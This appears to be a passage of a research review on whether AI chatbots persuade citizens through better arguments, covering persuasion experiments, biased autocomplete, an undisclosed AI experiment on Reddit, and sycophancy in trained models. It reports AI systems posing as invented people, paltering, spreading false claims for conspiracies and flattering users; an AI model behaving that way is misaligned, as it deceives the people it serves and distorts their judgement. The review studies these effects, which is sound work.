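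Zaghouani gives the example of 200 people discussing urban transport, 12 of whom care most about disability access. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles. One of the 12 challenges the clause, the system offers three new versions, and she picks one. This clearly improves on a draft that nobody can challenge, but she is still choosing from wording that the machine has written. She would have more control if she could write her own clause, which the rest of the group could then vote on.

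Rights like these help only if people use them. Hardly any of *Habermolt*'s users revised an opinion that their agent had submitted. A group that met to review the draft line by line might do better, because members would hear each other's objections, but the meeting would take up much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

Zaghouani suggests comparing the full design with human facilitation and with a mediator that has neither source links nor a veto. Two further versions would leave out either the display of sources or the right to challenge. The estimated cost is only $11,000 to $15,000 for about 750 participants. The planned measures include endorsement, perceived legitimacy and how well minority views survive, but none would show whether people ratified a text for the same reasons. Surveying participants on considerations and policies before and after deliberation would add little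 to the cost and give some evidence on that question.

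## Whether AI persuades through better arguments

A survey of residents' reasons could show whether a mediated group came to see an issue in the same way, but not what made people accept those reasons. What made them accept the reasons is hardest to tell with a chatbot that argues, because it talks to each resident alone and often persuades them. Suppose the logs of the high-street consultation contain no threats or flattery. The chatbot gave residents facts about traffic, safety and trade, and many residents changed their minds.

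Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, treats results like this as good news. He argues that models persuade the way people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that the psychological tricks people worry about add little. If that is right, it hardly matters that a machine delivered the argument in the high street, because the better argument prevailed.

But bad reasons change minds too. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle (2025) quotes Habermas's ideal of the "unforced force of the better argument" and adds that it works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A chatbot that argues for the closure supplies information about only one position, and some of it may be false.

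### Four routes to a changed mind

A resident may come to support the closure for a sound reason. For example, the chatbot may have pointed her to the ambulance service's figures, which settled her worry about delays once she read them. Her change of mind would then meet Habermas's demand that only the better argument should prevail.

She may instead have been persuaded by the number of claims. The chatbot made thirty in fifteen minutes, she could not check them, and she decided that a case with so much support must be right. Even if she cared only about the better argument, she would have had no way to tell which one it was.

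Tailoring and rapport are harder to judge. If the chatbot answers the pharmacist's question about deliveries, it has tailored its reply to her, as any good arguer would. That is different from using her age and voting record to pick whichever argument such people tend to fall for, or winning her over with a friendly manner.

She may also be influenced without noticing. The council's online form might offer to finish her sentences, always in favour of the closure, and she might persuade herself to support it as she writes.

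A single conversation can work in several of these ways at once, so checking that the chatbot gave reasons is not enough. A better test is whether a resident would still have changed her mind if the reasons had been worse. If poor arguments move residents as far as good ones, something other than the quality of the arguments is changing their minds, and the non-coercion presupposition fails even though they heard only arguments.

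### How far a conversation moves people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which was told to argue for a fixed position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

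The average version of the chatbot moved people by 9.4 points in about nine minutes. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they started out opposed. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41 per cent with one model and 52 per cent with another. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

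Model size mattered less than training. A tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5. The team also trained a reward model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would shift a person's opinion most, and had the chatbot send that one. For a small model that anyone can download, this raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. The Habermas Machine chooses its drafts in much the same way, except that its reward model predicts whether people will endorse a draft, not whether it will change their minds.

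People are harder to persuade about candidates. Before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the rise lasted a month. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports a shift of 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. A plan for one high street is probably more like the ballot measure than the presidential race, since few people have a party line to follow on it.

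The effects fade over time, though. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) contacted participants again five to ten months after conversations about British policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. This decline is somewhat reassuring for elections, but less so for consultations, where the council may count the replies the following week.

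### Evidence that the facts do the work

The best case for Stafford's view comes from research on conspiracy theories, which many psychologists thought facts could not touch. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied 2,044 believers. Some described their theory and their reasons for it to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it over three rounds. Others talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20 per cent in the first group, and the reduction was still there two months later. (The team corrected its samples in September 2026, and the estimate is still about 20 per cent.)

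*Just the facts* compares eight versions of this conversation among 1,297 people to find out what makes it effective. Belief still fell when participants knew that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they had to debate it, and when it offered information without trying to persuade. It also fell when the model kept its explanations concise, which suggests that sheer quantity is not always essential. The effect disappeared only when the model was told to persuade without any counterevidence. Belief fell further among people with a more open-minded style of thinking, as one would expect if they were weighing reasons.

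The effect does not seem to depend on people knowing they are talking to an AI either. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations still work when participants think the AI is human. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump, when there was little settled evidence to cite. A five-turn conversation reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control groups. One of these groups read a fact sheet, which cannot answer a person's particular reason for believing the theory.

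Lin and colleagues also found that their chatbots were much less persuasive without factual claims. But removing the facts is a rough test. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) objects that banning factual claims may make a model worse at everything, including persuasion. A chatbot that can't mention evidence will probably also sound hesitant and vague.

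A bigger gap in this evidence is that the AI was arguing for the truth in nearly all these conversations, so it already had the better argument. The results show that it persuaded people with facts, but they cannot show whether it would have failed if it had argued for something false.

### When the model argues for the wrong side

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. A fact-checking program rated 91 per cent of the theories false. The table shows the change in belief on a 100-point scale and the share of the model's checkable claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

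| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two rows, the false side did as well as the true side, within the margin of error. This is a serious problem for the optimistic view, because if people were following the better argument, the side with the evidence should have had a clear lead.

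The improvement in the third row came from a change in the model's behaviour, not in its listeners. When the instructions required accuracy, GPT-4o did not try to promote the theory in about 15 per cent of conversations, and it often started arguing against the theory once it began to set out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it had weaker material. GPT-5.2, asked to promote the theories without any instruction to be accurate, argued against them in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore give the truth an advantage, but the residents then depend on the developer for that advantage.

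Accurate claims can mislead as well. GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points under the accuracy rule, which Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, a council's chatbot could truthfully report that accidents fell by a third on a street that another town closed, but leave out that they rose on the next road.

The quality of the argument made some difference. In the first study, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. When a second conversation exposed the false claims, belief fell below its starting level, although part of the drop probably came from learning that the first AI had lied.

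The fourth study also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguments against the theory changed these posts about three times as much as arguments for it did, even though private beliefs moved about equally. These were mock posts, but the result fits Habermas's account well. People seem to be more careful about a claim when they have to endorse it publicly, which is a reason to hold the town meeting after residents have talked to the chatbot.

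### More claims than anyone can check

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims was the best predictor of how persuasive a conversation would be, which may explain why a false case does so well. They gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals. The most effective was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that relationship is causal, going from 10 claims to 25 adds about 4.5 points.

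Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested the idea by slowing the AI down. They first compared several models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000, but the AI was still more persuasive. The team then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, and limited some of the AI's replies to the length and speed of a human's.

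| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims works out to one every 23 seconds, and participants also had to use that time to read the rest of each message and type a reply.

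Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the link between the number of claims and persuasion, without choosing between them. Each claim may add a little weight. More claims may make it more likely that a person hears the one argument that matters to them. Or people may take the number itself as a sign that the case is strong. Habermas could accept the first two explanations if the claims were true and relevant. As an example of the second, the pharmacist may hear 36 points about air quality and footfall before she learns that lorries can come before ten, which is the point that convinces her. The third explanation has nothing to do with the better argument, because a weak case can contain as many claims as a strong one.

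Participants apparently couldn't tell when their conversation partner was wrong, which supports the worry, although it isn't foolish to trust a source that is usually right. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied. Their sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

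Some evidence counts against the volume account. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* compared seven models on two issues and found that instructing them to use information gave no overall advantage. Larger shifts were associated with calls to action, but not with explicit sources and numbers. The concise version in *Just the facts* also worked. Volume probably explains much of the AI's lead over people in long policy conversations, but it is probably not the only way a model can persuade.

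### Whether persuasion costs accuracy

Most of the claims the models made in the 2025 experiments were true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and it rated 81 per cent as accurate. They had first checked its judgement against that of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

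The study did not find that lies persuade better than the truth. When the team told one model to make up its evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also had no extra effect once the team accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one about voters, said much the same in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More likely, a model that has to produce 25 relevant facts runs out of good ones and adds false ones.

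If so, the trade-off is a side effect that developers can reduce. In the same experiments, training models to imitate earlier successful conversations raised their accuracy by about five percentage points without changing their persuasiveness. GPT-4o also argued against conspiracy theories almost as persuasively when it had to be accurate. Sticking to the truth makes an advocate much less persuasive when the case is bad but only slightly less when it is good, which is how argument should work.

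However, telling a model to be truthful does not guarantee that it will be. Lin and colleagues told their models to stay factual, but Vargiu and Nai report that those supporting right-leaning candidates made considerably more inaccurate claims, in every country and with every model. A council that checked only its chatbot's average accuracy could miss errors that all favoured one side.

### Personal details and a friendly manner

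Large experiments give little support to the common fear that AI will persuade people by learning their weak spots. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that using personal information about participants made AI only 0.43 points more persuasive, and no method of using it added more than one point. Lin and colleagues found no gain from personalisation. Neither did *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, where messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points and a generic message did as well as a personalised one.

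The main exception is a smaller experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 facts such as its opponent's age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64 per cent of comparisons that were not ties. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a human. The debate format or the model may explain why these results differ from those of the larger studies, but nobody has settled the question.

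These experiments measure what a personal profile adds to a conversation in which the chatbot can already respond to what the person types. It can answer the pharmacist's point about deliveries without knowing her date of birth. This kind of tailoring is harmless, and it may account for most of the tailoring that is useful.

Rapport seems to matter less than information when the aim is to change an opinion. Strategies built on sympathetic listening and on people's moral values did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues slowed their AI down, participants' ratings of its arguments fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and their sense that it understood them fell by about 7. (Flattery is a different matter, because it can change how willing a person is to hear objections.)

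Getting people to act may depend on things other than argument. In a further experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to an AI raised donations by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by about 7 pence. Participants rated the AI higher than the fundraisers on all seven techniques the team asked about. The gaps were largest for helping people plan how they would give and for leading them from small commitments to larger ones. Neither technique gives people a reason to think the charity deserves the money. The ratings may just reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, but they are a reason for caution in any consultation that ends by asking people to sign something.

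### Opinions that arrive with the wording

A writing assistant can change people's views without arguing for anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a GPT-3 assistant that the team had set up to favour one answer. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people who used it were twice as likely as those without it to write a paragraph agreeing with that answer, and were also more likely to hold that opinion in a survey afterwards.

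Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested the idea again with 2,582 people in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024). *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons while a model suggested how to continue their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the side the suggestions favoured, by about half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased.

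Two further results make this the clearest case of influence without argument. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments for the same side did. If reasons had caused the shift, people who could read the arguments should have changed their opinions at least as much. Telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, also did not prevent the shift.

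A warning about the AI's aim also made no difference in *Just the facts*, but participants in that study could examine the AI's arguments and reject them. Knowing that someone wants to convince you is no reason to ignore good evidence. An AI that finishes people's sentences gives them no arguments to examine, so they have no other protection when the warning fails.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that this happens because people who write with such an assistant stop searching their own memory for ideas and instead judge and build on the ones it offers. They still supply their own reasons, but the tool's suggestions determine which side they look for reasons on. If the council's comment box continues "Closing the high street would" with "make it safer for children", a parent may write honestly about a near miss outside the school, when she might otherwise have written about the ambulance.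 The council will count her as a supporter, and by then she will consider herself one too.

### Good arguments from an invented speaker

Hiding that an argument was written by AI can be wrong even when the argument is good. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Anyone whose mind changes can award the commenter a "delta". The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and its users and moderators did not know about the experiment until it was over.

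In some comments, the AI posed as invented people, including a trauma counsellor, a survivor of sexual abuse and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, the researchers used another model to guess the user's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. A draft of the results reported that the AI comments earned deltas several times as often as human ones. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish.

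Even if every argument in those comments was sound, the users had to assume that they were talking to people who meant what they wrote, and that assumption was false. The invented biographies made this worse, because a counsellor's remarks about her patients are evidence only if those patients exist. Someone who changed their mind because of such remarks did not follow the better argument.

Comments without a biography are harder to judge. If conspiracy dialogues work whether or not people think the AI is human, hiding the AI may not have made a purely factual comment any more or less persuasive. It would still violate the presupposition of sincerity and keep users from asking questions such as who had set up the account and why. Disclosure also seems to make an AI little less persuasive. Participants in the voter experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still did (Nature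 Asia, 2025). A council therefore has no good reason to hide its use of a chatbot, even if it wants the chatbot to be convincing.

### Comparing a chatbot with a deliberative poll

In most of these experiments, researchers told the model to persuade people. A council's chatbot might be told only to discuss the plan, but it would still influence people. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge such influence without deciding which opinions are correct, which is to check whether a conversation with a model moves people's opinions in the same direction as a Deliberative Poll does.

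The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and the behaviour of chatbots. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models and one of twelve topics. Three quarters discussed their topic and were given a suggested opening message that asked the model to be a discussion partner. The rest talked about travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion with the average change in the original poll.

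The two were positively related for questions about both American politics and AI. The travel group showed no such relation, so the match came from discussing the topic and not from using a chatbot. About 44 per cent of participants said that the conversation had changed their views. The six models had very similar effects, although participants rated the conversations quite differently.

This is modest evidence for the optimistic view. Deliberative Polls come closer to Habermas's conditions than most discussions do, and two processes that move people in the same direction may be giving them similar reasons. But any source of decent information might move people that way. If most people overestimate what a new kind of nuclear plant would cost, a Deliberative Poll will raise support by correcting them, and so will a chatbot or a leaflet. The experiment had no leaflet group, so it cannot show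 that the conversations worked anything like deliberation.

One result suggests that they did not. In the polls, people's opinions drew closer together, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed. After the chatbot conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out and the gap between the parties had not changed. The increase in spread was not clearly larger than in the travel group, so it is safer to conclude that the chatbots failed to bring people together than that they drove them apart. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given people the answers they wanted to hear, but did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that people talking to a chatbot never have to face someone who disagrees.

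Averages can also hide differences in how people changed their minds. Imagine that a poll raises support for the street closure from 5 to 6 on a ten-point scale because everyone reads the accident figures, while a chatbot produces the same rise because half the residents jump by two points after a burst of claims and the rest ignore it. Both would score equally well on the benchmark. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a model can move opinion in the same direction as a poll through a different mechanism, and they advise developers not to train models towards the benchmark. They also point out that polls go out of date, that human organisers choose the briefing materials, and that a model might sometimes inform people better than the poll did, in which case a mismatch would unfairly count against the model.

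### An experiment that would separate the routes

Researchers could directly measure how much the quality of arguments persuades people by varying it while keeping everything else the same. They could choose a plan that few people know about and write two sets of arguments for it, one sound and one flawed. The sets would have the same length, tone and number of claims, but each argument in the flawed set would contain an error that a careful reader could find, such as a figure from the wrong year or a comparison that leaves out a neighboring road. They would then randomly assign residents to a chatbot that uses one set or the other.

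If the sound arguments move people by S points and the flawed ones by F, then S − F is the part of the effect that depends on the quality of the arguments. If S is 12 and F is 10, the chatbot looks very persuasive and has given only reasons, but just two of the twelve points come from those reasons being good. The results on conspiracy theories suggest that the difference could be about that small in an ordinary conversation, or even zero.

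The team could then change one condition at a time. Some chatbots would make ten claims and others forty. In a separate test, some would reply at once and others after a minute and a half. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues changed length and speed together, so they could not tell whether people needed fewer claims or more time to think. Some chatbots would know the resident's age and politics. Other residents would have a search engine and ten extra minutes to check the claims, or a second chatbot arguing the opposite case. If F fell from 10 to 3 when people could check the claims or hear an opponent, while S stayed at 12, the council would know to give residents the same help in its consultation.

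To test for unnoticed influence, another group would see no arguments and write their comments with a biased autocomplete tool. Any shift in their views could not come from the quality of the chatbot's reasons. Everyone would answer again a month later and explain their view to a neighbour who disagreed, since the conspiracy experiments suggest that people hold claims to a higher standard in public. The team would also have to correct the flawed arguments afterwards, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did.

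A council can limit its own chatbot to short replies that make a few claims at a time, each with a source, before the results are in. Judging by the contest with the debaters, limiting length and speed would reduce the chatbot's persuasive effect by about four points. That loss would matter to a campaign, but not to a council that only wants to know what its residents think after hearing the arguments.

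## Whether sycophancy keeps participants from the better argument

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. It makes people surer of the opinions they already hold, rather than moving them towards new ones as a persuasive chatbot does. Short replies with sources would do little for a resident whose chatbot picks only the sources that support her. Every claim she reads could be true, and she would still arrive at the town hall without having seen the best objection to her view.

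### How training comes to reward agreement

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings. Raters compare two replies to the same message, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters favor agreement even slightly more than they should, the reward model will also score agreeable replies too highly.

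In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset of human preferences, had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features such as truthfulness, and fitted a regression to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was small, however. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

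The team also found that the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing reply that endorsed the user's misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 per cent of the time.

A slight preference can matter a lot because of how training uses the scores. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several replies to one message, and training favours or discourages each reply according to

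(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a chatbot writes two equally accurate replies about the high street, and the one that opens by praising the resident's view scores 7.2 while the other scores 7.0. The average is 7.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the formula gives +1 and −1. Scores of 9 and 5 would give the same values. So when two replies differ only in praise, training pushes as hard towards praise as it would towards a much better answer. Real replies differ in many ways at once, which weakens this effect but does not remove it.

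In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the update was slightly off, but the users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it without a specific test for sycophancy. A council that judged its chatbot by residents' satisfaction would also be relying on user approval.

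Newer work suggests that human raters are only part of the cause of sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often raters in three datasets chose the more agreeable of two replies. In the dataset used by Sharma and colleagues, the preferred reply was more agreeable 35.5 per cent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 per cent of the time. In a dataset with raters from five countries, the figures were almost equal. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where the user was right. But when users made false claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to one public website still favoured the agreeable reply by 23 percentage points.

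Companies now also use language models as judges during training, and these judges can introduce sycophancy too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small model on criteria for 20 such values. It wrongly agreed with users 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The difference was modest, and the team had picked values likely to produce one. But a council might want a consultation tool to be supportive and promote social harmony.

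Choosing harmless training data doesn't fully prevent sycophancy either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can learn sycophantic agreement from neutral examples, depending on which other model generated them.

### How often current models give in

A chatbot that agrees with a true claim is not being sycophantic, so a test of sycophancy has to establish whether the user was right. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that models were sycophantic in 58 per cent of interactions in SycEval, a 2025 benchmark on mathematics and medicine, but that figure includes cases where the model gave up a wrong answer because the user had corrected it. More worryingly, models were most likely to adopt a false belief when the user supplied a citation. A shopkeeper with an official-looking report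 could probably get more agreement from a chatbot than one who only insisted.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only inappropriate agreement, meaning a failure to challenge a claim that needs correcting. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit such agreement and sent them to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. The rate ranged from 0.18 per cent to 47.88 per cent, with some of the Claude models close to zero, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Because the messages were deliberately difficult and came from invented users, these rates do not estimate how often inappropriate agreement happens in ordinary use. Several developers have also released newer models since the study.

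The user's attitude also affected how often the models agreed inappropriately. The average rate across models was 34 per cent when the message signalled that the user did not want to hear disagreement, and 14 per cent when the user seemed open to it. Assistants may therefore be least likely to challenge residents who have little interest in the better argument.

Giving a model information about the user makes sycophancy worse. When the team put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the rise came from information about the user and not just from extra text. Penn State, describing a study of extended conversations, likewise reports that a stored profile increased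 agreeableness most, and that models mirrored users' politics more when they could accurately infer them. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, add that the effects also depend on the model's role, so a council has reason to test its assistant in the role it will actually perform.

### What flattery does to people

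Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In cases from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the user 51 per cent of the time.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Some participants received replies that endorsed their side of a personal conflict, and the rest received disapproving replies. The table shows the effect of endorsement.

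| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, eight-turn live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither the tone nor the label changed these effects. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and often described the flattering model as objective or fair. In an exploratory analysis, flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This may be the most important result for a public consultation.

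The experiments involved quarrels with friends and relatives rather than policy disputes. They also had no neutral condition, so the gap could come partly from flattery making people surer and partly from disapproval making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as endorsement, so even a bland, even-handed assistant may influence opinions.

Steve Rathje and colleagues addressed both limits in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), which reports three experiments on American political issues with 3,285 people. Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their view, another with one instructed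 to question it, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

According to Iyer, the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and 4.0 points more certain. The questioning chatbot made them 2.3 points less extreme than in the control group. These are small changes from one brief chat. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, so the results are better evidence of what flattery can do than of what an ordinary assistant does.

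The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. A chatbot that gave people one-sided facts supporting their position left them with more extreme views than one that gave them facts against it. When neither chatbot offered facts, flattery and disagreement had similar effects on extremity. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Removing every compliment from a council's chatbot could therefore leave most of the problem in place.

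### Two neighbours and one assistant

Suppose a shopkeeper and a cyclist consult the same assistant before a town meeting. The shopkeeper asks whether the case for closing the high street holds up, and the assistant replies that the accident figures cover only two years, too short a period to establish a trend. The cyclist asks about the case against closing it, and the assistant replies that nobody has given a source for the claim that half the street's trade arrives by car. Both criticisms are fair, but the assistant doesn't tell the shopkeeper that the accidents cluster outside the school, or the cyclist that the pharmacist's supplier cannot turn a lorry in the back lane. So each thinks the other side has a weak case.

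Participants who don't allow for an assistant's sycophancy can become much too confident that the other side's case is weak. Suppose each starts with even odds that it is weak, and assumes that the assistant would call a weak case weak 90 per cent of the time and a strong one weak 30 per cent of the time. A verdict of "weak" then triples those odds, raising their confidence from 50 to 75 per cent. But if the assistant tends to side with whoever is asking, it might call the opposing case weak 95 per cent of the time when it is weak and 90 per cent when it is strong. The verdict then provides almost no evidence, and their confidence should rise only to 51 per cent.

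Long conversations can compound the error. If the cyclist asks three times in different words and treats each answer as independent evidence, her odds go from even to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 per cent. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a theoretical model with a similar result, in which even a perfectly rational user can grow falsely confident as a sycophantic AI validates bolder and bolder versions of a hunch.

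*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this kind of tailoring on political questions. The researchers built artificial users with five political identities, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and had them argue with chatbots about immigration, vaccines and elections. The chatbots tended to adopt their users' framing. The artificial users had instructions to keep arguing until the chatbot either agreed or clearly never would, so some of what looks like pandering could be a fair concession to an argument. That explanation would be much less convincing if the same chatbot conceded opposite conclusions to users on opposite sides.

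Neither neighbour can detect the problem alone, because each has seen only one conversation and everything in it is true. A fact-checker might find no errors in either one. The neighbours would discover the problem as soon as they compared their conversations.

### Whether flattery breaks the presuppositions

The non-coercion presupposition fails in the shopkeeper's and the cyclist's conversations with the assistant, even though nobody has threatened them, because the objections each of them saw depended on what they wanted to hear. Comparing their screens would show which objections each of them missed.

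The town meeting can correct this if somebody mentions the school crossing and the shopkeeper listens. Residents who only fill in a form after talking to the assistant get no such correction. Even at a meeting, someone already sure that the other side's case is weak may give it little attention. The results on personal conflicts suggest this, although conceding a point about traffic differs from apologising to a friend.

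The motivation presupposition is harder to assess. A resident who consults an assistant to find the best plan can come away with a one-sided case and still want the best plan. But flattery also rewards her for holding her view, whatever its merits, and she may come back for that reward. Participants in the live chats said they were more likely to use the flattering model again. People can enjoy agreement without it shaping their beliefs, though, and none of these experiments directly measured whether participants believed something because they enjoyed the agreement.

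Flattery can also make it harder for people to know why they hold a view. A commentary on ArcaMax, based on its writers' February 2026 paper, argues that sycophancy undermines people's capacity to know their own minds. In Habermas's terms, this would be close to internal coercion, since the shopkeeper could believe that the argument had convinced him when much of his conviction came from the praise.

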